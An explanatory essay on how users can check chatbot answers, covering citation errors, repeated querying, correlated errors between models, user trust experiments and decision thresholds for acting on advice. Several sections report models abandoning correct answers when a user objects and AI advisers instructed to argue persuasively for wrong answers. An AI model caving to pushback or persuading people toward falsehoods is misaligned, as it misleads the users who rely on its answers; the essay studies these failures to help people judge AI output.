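Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a check confirms 95% of its right answers. If the check also confirms 95% of the wrong ones, a confirmed answer is still only 80% likely to be right. If it confirms half of the wrong ones, the figure is 88%, and if it confirms 5% of them, 99%. In general, if *a* is the share of answers that are right, and the check confirms a share *s* of right answers and *f* of wrong ones, a confirmed answer is right with probability

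*as* ÷ (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

To keep *f* low, the check's errors should be independent of the first answer's, so that whatever made the answer wrong doesn't also mislead the check. An independent check doesn't have to be very reliable. A friend with a poor memory for tax rules makes mistakes, but seldom the same ones as the chatbot. ChatGPT's assurance about *Varghese*, however, was not at all independent of its first answer.

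### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Sources make an answer easier to check, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) note in their research review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. But a citation can be wrong even when its source exists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put legal questions to 15 models without internet access and examined 5,140 of their citations to laws and rulings. Only 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% referred to a real law or ruling that did not support the claim, and 1.6% to one that did not exist.

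GPT-5.4 classified the citations, and a legal team that checked a sample by hand agreed with it in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a bad citation. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 itself to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B.

Checking whether a cited law exists would barely help here. A search would find 98.4% of the citations, but only 54% of those would support the claim, compared with 53% of all the citations. A search can expose an invented case like *Varghese*, but when most bad citations are to real documents, the user has to read the document to catch them.

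Models that search for documents before answering make mistakes too. Manrique and colleagues cite earlier research in which two commercial legal research tools of this kind answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time.

Reading the source helps people find errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, and another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A third group saw an explanation attributed to "a different AI", which the researchers had in fact told to justify the answer. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the overall acceptance and accuracy that they report.

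| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 |
| Another AI's explanation | 98% | 59% | 25 |

People who read the explanation were the fastest, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, because most of the answers were right and they accepted nearly all of the right ones. People given the three paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected more right answers, possibly because the relevant passage was sometimes missing.

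This experiment counted an answer as right if it matched the article. Outside the experiment, the source itself may be wrong, biased or about a different situation. Readers can check for this by lateral reading, which means leaving the page to look up who runs the site and what others say about it and its claims, rather than judging the page by its design or tone. Other people's descriptions are more likely to differ between good and bad sources than a page's description of itself, which is usually favourable either way.

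Lateral reading could have helped the employee with the tax return. A chatbot that treated the employee as a freelancer might well have linked to a guide for freelancers that supported its whole answer. A separate search for the home office deduction would probably have turned up the IRS page and exposed the error. Readers still have to notice when pages copy one another, since ten websites repeating the same press release count as one source.

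### Asking again in a fresh conversation

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" leaves its first answer in the conversation, where it can influence the second. In a new conversation, the model answers from the question alone. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong and the model may be guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their method asks a model the same question several times, usually ten, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

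*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + ...).

When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, their entropy would be 0.97 bits. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 3.32 bits if all ten differed.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that also counted differences in wording. The models tested are now old. A user can do a rough version of this by asking a question three times and comparing what the answers mean.

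Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama model repeated about 12% of its hallucinations identically in all ten attempts. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some question sets, nearly half of the answers that models repeated with the same meaning were wrong.

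Getting the same answer repeatedly is a particularly weak sign of accuracy on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, with 50 attempts at each question. The model's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its attempts agreed. In a smaller test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where its attempts agreed this strongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20%.

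Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer for only 56% of a sample of 48 questions. Rewording a question or reordering its options is therefore a better test than repeating the question exactly.

Repeating a question may also become less useful as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared small and large models from the Qwen and Llama families. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many, or slightly more, that were the same every time. Semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, did about as well as chance at detecting the repeated errors. This is partly true by definition, since those errors don't vary.

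Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If it repeats 8 of those errors every time the user asks, asking again can expose at most the other 12. If a better model makes 10 errors but still repeats the same 8, asking again can expose at most 2.

The home office error might well persist, because every fresh conversation would start from the same question, which didn't mention that the user was an employee.

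### How often do two models make the same mistake?

A second model can catch errors that the first would repeat, provided it doesn't make them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random.

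Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2) and pick the same wrong option on about a third of those, so they agree on a wrong answer about once. If instead both are wrong on 12 questions and pick the same wrong option on 60% of those, they agree on a wrong answer about 7 times.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
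|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98% | 91% |

Agreement between models makes an answer more credible whether or not the models share errors, but 9% of the agreed answers are wrong when they do, compared with 2% when they don't.

The assumption that both models are wrong on 12 questions is only a little pessimistic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate is

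*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, the chance that both are wrong is 4% plus 16% of *ρ*, the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 recent models on two sets of questions, which would give about 11% and 10%.

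Disagreement between two models is a useful warning even when the models share some errors. The two models in the example disagree on about 21 questions, and the first model is wrong on 13 of these. A user who looked up those 21 answers would find 13 of the first model's 20 errors, compared with about 4 if they checked 21 answers at random.

Agreement is also weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, because two models that are both wrong have to agree. If both were wrong on 12 questions, 86% of their agreed answers would be right, down from 91% with four options. Open questions allow more ways to be wrong, so a shared wrong answer is less likely. Tan and colleagues looked at short-answer questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. The employee would therefore learn more by asking both models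 which people could claim the deduction for 2025 than by asking whether it applied.

Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, and that more accurate models had more similar errors. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 models to infer which claims each model treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of inferring what the models accepted, that share rose slightly. A model from a different family may make more errors, even if they are less similar to the first model's.

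Predictions seem especially prone to shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Still, a tenant who asks three chatbots what a court would award shouldn't treat matching answers as three independent opinions.

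### Does it help to ask many models?

Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

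The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%, so the researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Users should choose the best model if they know which one it is, but otherwise they would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

Some errors are common to nearly every model. Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model without a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

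### Why the second model should not see the first answer

A second chatbot's opinion is less independent if the user pastes in the first chatbot's answer and asks whether it is correct, because models tend to agree with other models' answers.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and asked again. When three peers gave the right answer and the other three gave different wrong ones, the models changed 15.6% of their right answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models changed 62.9%, though this rate varied widely between models and was 95.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B. Unanimous right answers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

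Wrong peers also made the models' errors more alike. In 56.8% of cases where a model's answer was already wrong, it switched to the wrong answer its peers had agreed on. Telling the models to think step by step made them more resistant to wrong peers but less likely to accept a correction.

Conformity at these rates could weaken a second opinion. In the example with shared errors, suppose the second model sees the first model's answer and reacts as strongly as the small models did to six unanimous peers. The two models would then agree on 91 questions instead of 79, but only 84% of the agreed answers would be right, instead of 91%. The first model alone is right 80% of the time, so the gain would be small. One answer would probably sway a model less than six would, and larger models may resist more, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

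Larger models can still abandon a right answer when the first model's wrong answer comes with an argument. In one part of *Who Flips?*, models with reasoning switched off read arguments that other models had written for wrong options. GPT-5.1 abandoned 15.5% of its right answers, and the range across the seven models was 13.6% to 99%. The models that were hardest to sway also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments, so a confident explanation from a strong model may be especially likely to mislead a second one.

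The "different AI" in Irons and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case because it was instructed to defend the answer. People accepted 59% of the wrong answers it defended. A user creates much the same situation by asking a second chatbot to explain why the first is right.

To get a more independent opinion, a user can give the second model the question and any facts about their situation that might matter, leave out the first model's answer, and compare the two answers themselves. If the employee sent both chatbots the same incomplete question, both might assume that the employee was self-employed, even if the models shared no other weaknesses.

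### A proof too long to read

Some claims can be checked by a method that shares almost none of the model's errors. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years.

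In Lean, every statement has an exact meaning, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If one step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof, however plausible the step looks. In the formula at the start, *f* is close to zero. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

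People still have to check that such a proof ends with the theorem they meant and relies on no extra assumptions. This takes expertise but is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

Most everyday claims can't be checked like this. A proof in Lean depends only on axioms and definitions, but a claim about a birthday, a side effect or a train time depends on facts that someone has to observe or record. Many claims also lack an exact meaning. No set of rules determines what a court would have awarded the tenant, and a program couldn't check whether a settlement was "fair" without a definition, which people would disagree about.

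Parts of some everyday questions can be checked mechanically. A spreadsheet can confirm a sum, and running code can show that it fails. A program could also apply the rules for the home office deduction without error, but it would still give the employee the wrong answer if someone had entered "self-employed".

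## Why do accepting and challenging both feel as if they work?

People who use chatbots every day get plenty of practice at deciding which answers to believe, but practice teaches them little unless they find out whether they judged correctly. Few everyday claims can be checked automatically, as a formal proof can, and users often never learn whether an answer was right. They then have to judge their habits by how things seem to be going, and things can seem to be going well whether they accept every answer or challenge every one.

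### Can people recognise an adviser that is always wrong?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI, GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which option to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

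On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The share of people who then switched to its answer shows how much its record had affected their trust.

The first experiment, with 123 students, showed participants the correct answer after each conversation. The second, with 128, gave no such feedback, and the third, with 420, randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The third also made persuasion harder on the last question. In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about that question, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

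| Share who switched on the last question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second experiment, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third experiment, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third experiment, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they trusted the adviser less if it had been wrong, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row didn't reduce their trust. In the third experiment, the adviser with four wrong answers even persuaded more people than the one with a perfect record, 48% against 38%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

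Feedback did not make people good at spotting errors. In the third experiment, the 67% who gave up a right answer had been about 95% confident in it, but switched because an adviser with a good record told them to. They had learned how much to trust the adviser in general, which made them likely to follow it the first time it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who had watched the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure of their answers would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

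### Trust starts high

Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable. The fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. In the first conversation, before they had seen the adviser's record, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers.

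By the last question, 90% switched if the AI had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. A good record could therefore raise trust only a little, while a poor one lowered it a lot. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which was not a statistically significant difference. This may be because the human advisers explained themselves badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

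If users start with high trust in the model and lose it only when they learn of errors, those who never learn of any will keep trusting it about as much as they did at first.

People noticed some errors without feedback. On the first four questions of the second experiment, participants who disagreed with the adviser accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often. Yet on the last question they trusted it just as much. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

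This partial resistance depended on participants already being confident. In a pooled estimate across the experiments, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it if participants had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive if they had been 50% confident. Someone asking about a claim they can't verify is usually closer to 50%.

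These experiments may exaggerate how easily people are misled. Participants earned no money for right answers, all five conversations were in a single session, and the AI was trying to persuade people. A chatbot that is simply mistaken may argue less skilfully. The experiments also compared perfect feedback with none at all, but real users sometimes get hints that aren't fully reliable, such as a colleague's doubts.

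### Learning to read misleading confidence scores

People can learn quickly when feedback is immediate and reliable. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of a judgement task. Each round showed a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had more and its confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help, and the AI was right half the time.

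The scores meant different things in different groups. One group saw inflated scores, and the AI was more likely wrong than right unless it reported about 75% or more. These participants judged 55% of verdicts correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. A group whose scores were too low improved from 62% to 88%, about the same as a group with sensible scores. In the fourth group, a high score meant the AI was probably wrong. Participants' accuracy in that group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them hardly learned the pattern.

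Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. A person who sees a score *c* believes that the AI is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much attention they pay to its score. After each round, they compare *v* with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and change *b* by

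*α*(*g* − *v*),

where *α* is how fast they learn. They adjust *w* in a similar way. At the start, participants typically took a score of 50% to mean that the AI was about 65% likely to be right, so their trust started high too.

Everyone in this experiment received feedback, so it can't show what happens without feedback. In the model, though, a person who never learns *g* has no error to correct, so *b* and *w* don't change. That fits the flat results in the second row of the table above. A user could also do worse than learn nothing by treating every answer that causes no trouble as correct. This in effect sets *g* to 1, so their trust will gradually rise. Li and Steyvers did not test this last step, which is an inference from the model.

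### What someone who accepts everything sees

Suppose a user accepts 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and discovers only two of the errors, perhaps through a missed train or a rejected form. The other 98 answers caused no trouble, so the chatbot seems to be right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

In general, if *a* is the model's accuracy and *d* is the share of its errors that come to light, its apparent accuracy is

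1 − (1 − *a*)*d*.

When users discover one error in ten, a model with 60% accuracy appears to have 96%, and one with 90% accuracy appears to have 99%, so a 30-point difference looks like 3 points.

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. The actual share is far higher for train times and close to zero for predictions like the one the tenant followed.

The mistake is to count an answer as right because no error has come to light. A more careful user would count only the answers whose outcome they had learned. If they learned the outcome of one in ten of the 80 right answers and one in ten of the 20 wrong ones, they would know of 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and would correctly estimate 80% accuracy. But right answers are often easier to confirm than wrong ones are to discover. If the user confirmed half of the right answers and still discovered only 2 errors, they would count 40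 right answers out of 42 and estimate 95%.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call a learning environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. They compare the setting where people learn something with the setting where they later apply it. In their example, a personnel manager hires only applicants with high test scores. The manager sees how those people perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so experience can't show whether the test picks the right people.

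More experience doesn't necessarily help. After 1,000 answers, the user in the example would have noticed 20 failures and would be even more confident in the 98% success rate. Random errors in a record tend to even out as it grows, but this error is systematic because the user counts nine of every ten failures as successes.

Hogarth (2002) points out in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* that taking one action can prevent someone from learning what would have followed from another. The tenant settled, so no judgment would ever contradict the chatbot.

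Missing feedback can also preserve distrust. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once turned out badly and so never discover that it has improved. Someone who noticed a chatbot make a tax error in 2024 may have stopped asking chatbots about tax, and so would not find out if a later model got the same questions right.

### What someone who challenges everything sees

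A user who challenges every answer gets a response each time, which can look like the feedback that a user who accepts every answer lacks. Lee's results for the small model Qwen3-4B show what the challenging user might see. When challenged, the model abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. For simplicity, assume that wrong answers either stay the same or become right.

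| Out of 100 answers | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 57 | 9 | 66 |
| Wrong at first | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Of the final answers, 28 are wrong. The model kept 19 wrong answers and changed 9 right answers to wrong ones. The user can see only the bottom row, which they can naturally read as 24 errors caught and 76 answers confirmed, with no errors left.

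Challenging did some good here, since accepting every first answer would have left 34 errors. The model's response to a challenge was also some evidence of accuracy, since an answer was 66% likely to be right before the challenge and 75% likely if the model kept it. When the model changed its answer, the new one was right about 62% of the time. A user who treats a kept or changed answer as settled is therefore much too confident.

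The number of errors a user seems to catch by challenging a model depends on the model, and a harmful habit can seem more productive than a helpful one. In Saadat and Nemzer's test of 200 questions, a user who asked GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" would have counted at least 78 errors caught, even though the number of right answers fell by half. With Gemini 3 Pro, the same user would have counted as few as 9, although accuracy rose. On Tran's short factual questions, where bare challenges corrected almost no wrong answers, a user could also have seen many answers change with little improvement.

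A model can withdraw even answers to which it assigned a high probability. Lee found that Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of its right answers with an assigned probability of at least 90%.

### Why neither response counts against the habit

Challenging an answer seems worthwhile however the model responds. If the model withdraws the answer, the user seems to have caught an error, and if it defends the answer, the answer seems to have passed a test.

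People who count a challenge as a success whether the model defends its answer or withdraws it will find the habit hard to unlearn. They will feel successful every time, so by Bayes' rule the feeling is no evidence of whether challenges make the model's answers better or worse. Only discovering that a defended answer was wrong, or that a withdrawn one had been right, would count against the habit, and both discoveries require an outside check.

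If the employee with the home office question asked "Are you sure?" and the chatbot repeated its "yes", they would feel reassured. If it switched to "no", they would be glad they had asked. Only "no" would be correct, but either answer would encourage them to ask "Are you sure?" next time.

Hogarth and colleagues retell a more extreme case from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and the patients he picked out always developed the disease because he was spreading it from one tongue to the next with his hands.

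The physician's test caused the results that seemed to confirm it, and a challenge can do the same. In nine of the 24 changes in the tally, the chatbot abandoned a right answer because the user objected, and the user counted the change as an error found. The user could discover these nine mistakes by looking up the answers, whereas checking on the patients later would only have strengthened the physician's belief, because they really did fall ill. Hogarth describes feedback that increases people's confidence in a mistaken belief, and a chatbot's response to a challenge can easily become feedback of that kind.

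Experiments support parts of this explanation. Lee measured how often the model changed its answers, and Jones and colleagues showed that people don't learn whom to trust without feedback. The account of how users interpret a withdrawal or a defence is mostly inference, because Lee's experiment had no human users. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, when an AI adviser disagreed with a participant and didn't back down, it persuaded the participant 71% of the time. When it did back down, only 8% of participants ended up with the answer it had first argued for. Participants seem to have believed the adviser when it withdrew its answer, although those who knew the subject best may also have been the ones who got it to back down.

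In those conversations, they were right to do so. The AI backed down in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer and in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a right one. But the researchers had told it what to argue, so when it gave up a false position, it was often returning to what it would have said anyway. In ordinary use, a chatbot starts with its own answer, so backing down is much weaker evidence that the answer was wrong. Someone who learned from those conversations that models back down only when they are wrong would badly misjudge GPT-5.2, which also backs down when it is right.

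Challenging an answer does not always leave users satisfied with the new reply. In Biswas and Lin's chat logs, people who had disputed an answer disputed the next one too about 35% of the time. A direct test would assign some people to accept a model's answers and others to challenge them, then ask both groups how many errors they thought they had missed. Giving half of each group the correct answers along the way would show whether feedback changes the habit.

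### Does being able to argue protect people?

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Half of the participants talked to the AI and could question it, while the others saw only a message naming one answer as correct, with no reasons. On the last question, where the advice was always wrong, 42% of those who talked to the AI switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message.

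Across the four experiments, participants asked probing questions in about half of the conversations and openly disagreed in 31%. Longer conversations generally offered little or no protection against being persuaded. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not.

Talking to the AI seems to have helped people spot some false claims, at least on questions where they were already confident. In the third experiment, among people without feedback who disagreed with the AI on the first four questions, the AI persuaded 81% in conversation when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With the bare message, the figures were 25% and 32%, so people showed no sign of telling good advice from bad. Conversation also made the AI more persuasive, and on the last question this effect outweighed the benefit.

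### Does taking advice make people more confident?

Users may feel that an answer has helped before they know any outcome. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. The adviser was right only about half the time on that question, so there was little reason to expect better answers. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, "I don't know" responses nearly disappeared, which fits the same pattern.

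Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, gave 300 people a more open-ended task, planning four events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. About half, chosen at random, received a plan from GPT-4 for the second and third events. Before and after planning each event, everyone rated on a seven-point scale their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information.

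Receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised people's self-confidence, but the evidence is weak. On average, self-confidence after the task was no higher with advice than without it. The groups differed in how closely self-confidence after the task matched self-confidence before it, which suggests that advice raised it mainly for people who started out unsure. In an earlier experiment, where 200 people chose whether to ask for advice, self-confidence rose more among those who declined it. Advice also didn't affect how confident people felt about planning the fourth event on their own.

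The researchers had secretly deleted three important steps from each of the AI's plans. People who received advice included 18% of the deleted steps in their own plans, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. Yet their plans were better overall, covering about 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for people who worked alone. They had good reason to feel that the advice had helped, and nothing on the screen showed what it had left out.

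## When should someone accept, challenge, check or withhold judgement?

Users can't learn from experience alone whether their habits work, but they can often estimate how serious a mistake would be and how long it would take to look the answer up. With those estimates and a rough idea of how likely the answer is to be right, they can decide whether to accept it, challenge it, check it or withhold judgement.

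### How sure does someone need to be before acting?

Suppose acting on a right answer gains *B*, acting on a wrong one loses *L*, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the answer is right with probability *p*, acting on it is worth, on average,

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is more than zero only when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm of treating someone who is healthy.

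The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. It is 50% if they are equal, 90% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 99% if the loss is 99 times the gain. *B* and *L* also depend on what happens if the user does nothing. Untreated malaria can kill quickly, so treating it gains a great deal, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

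A mistake does less harm if the user can undo it. Say a chatbot recommends a $100 train ticket that would save a traveller $20 if it is valid on their route. If the ticket is non-refundable, buying it is worthwhile on average only if the chance that it is valid is above 83%. If the traveller can return it for a $5 fee, this threshold falls to 20%, provided they discover the error in time. If they have only a 50% chance of doing so, an invalid ticket loses them $52.50 on average and the threshold is 72%.

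### What is an outside check worth?

If a perfect check is also available and takes time, money and effort worth *C*, someone who uses it will act if the answer is right and do nothing if it is wrong. Checking is therefore worth *pB* − *C*.

A user who would otherwise accept the answer gets *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* without the check. They should therefore check when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *C*.

A user who would otherwise not act gets zero without the check, so they should check when

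*pB* > *C*.

A check is useful to a user who would otherwise accept a claim because it can catch an error, and to a more cautious user because it can confirm a right answer they would have missed. If *B* and *L* are both $100, a perfect check is worth $50 to someone who is 50% sure the claim is right, $10 at 90% and $1 at 99%. Making both amounts ten times larger leaves the threshold at 50% but makes the check worth ten times as much.

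Real checks can be worth less than this because they are sometimes wrong, or more because they can also reveal the correct answer. Users can sometimes lower *C* by splitting a hard problem into steps that are quick to check, as Yang and colleagues suggest.

The employee with the home office question might have been 80% sure of the chatbot's "yes". If an unlawful claim would cost them $200 in penalties and trouble, a 20% chance of error means that accepting the answer unchecked would cost them $40 on average. Reading the IRS page takes perhaps ten minutes, which most people would value at less than $40.

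### A quiz answer, a filing deadline and a drug dose

The table applies these formulas to three cases. All the figures are invented, and the dollar amounts stand for how much each outcome matters to the user.

In the first case, someone asks a chatbot what year a film came out and wants to repeat the answer at dinner. In the second, someone who could file an appeal today reads in a chatbot's answer that the deadline is next Friday. Another week of work would improve the appeal slightly, but missing the deadline would mean losing it. In the third, a parent asks how much medicine to give a child with a mild fever.

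| | Quiz answer | Filing deadline | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the answer is right (*B*) | $1 | $100 | $50 |
| Loss if the answer is wrong (*L*) | $1 | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| Action threshold | 50% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Probability that the answer is right (*p*) | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Value of a check to someone who would accept | $0.15 | $300 | $2,500 |
| Value of a check to someone who would not act | $0.85 | $90 | $47.50 |
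| Cost of a check (*C*) | $0.50 | $10 | $10 |
| Best response | Accept | Check | Check |

The diner should accept the answer, since looking it up would be more trouble than the errors it would prevent. For the person with the appeal, calling the court is worthwhile whether they were inclined to wait or to file today. If the court's office is closed, they should file today, which is safe whatever the deadline is. They can still withhold judgement about the deadline itself.

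The parent should call a pharmacist, and if they can't reach one, they should not give the dose based only on the chatbot's answer. Many wrong doses would do little harm, so *L* must be an average over the possible errors. Even if *L* were only $5,000, the threshold would be 99%, still above the parent's 95%. A dangerous illness would raise *B* and lower the threshold, but it would also be a reason to call for emergency help.

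### When can a bare challenge change the decision?

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a medical test is useful only if the result is likely to affect the patient's treatment. Similarly, asking a model "Are you sure?" is useful only if its reply is likely to affect what the user does. Suppose the model keeps 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones when asked.

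| Probability that the first answer is right | Quiz answer | Filing deadline | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| If the model keeps it | 90% | 93% | 97% |
| If the model withdraws it | 41% | 53% | 70% |
| Needed to act | 50% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

The user should not act on the model's answer about the deadline or the dose, even if the model keeps it when challenged. An answer the model keeps is more likely to be right, but still not likely enough to act on.

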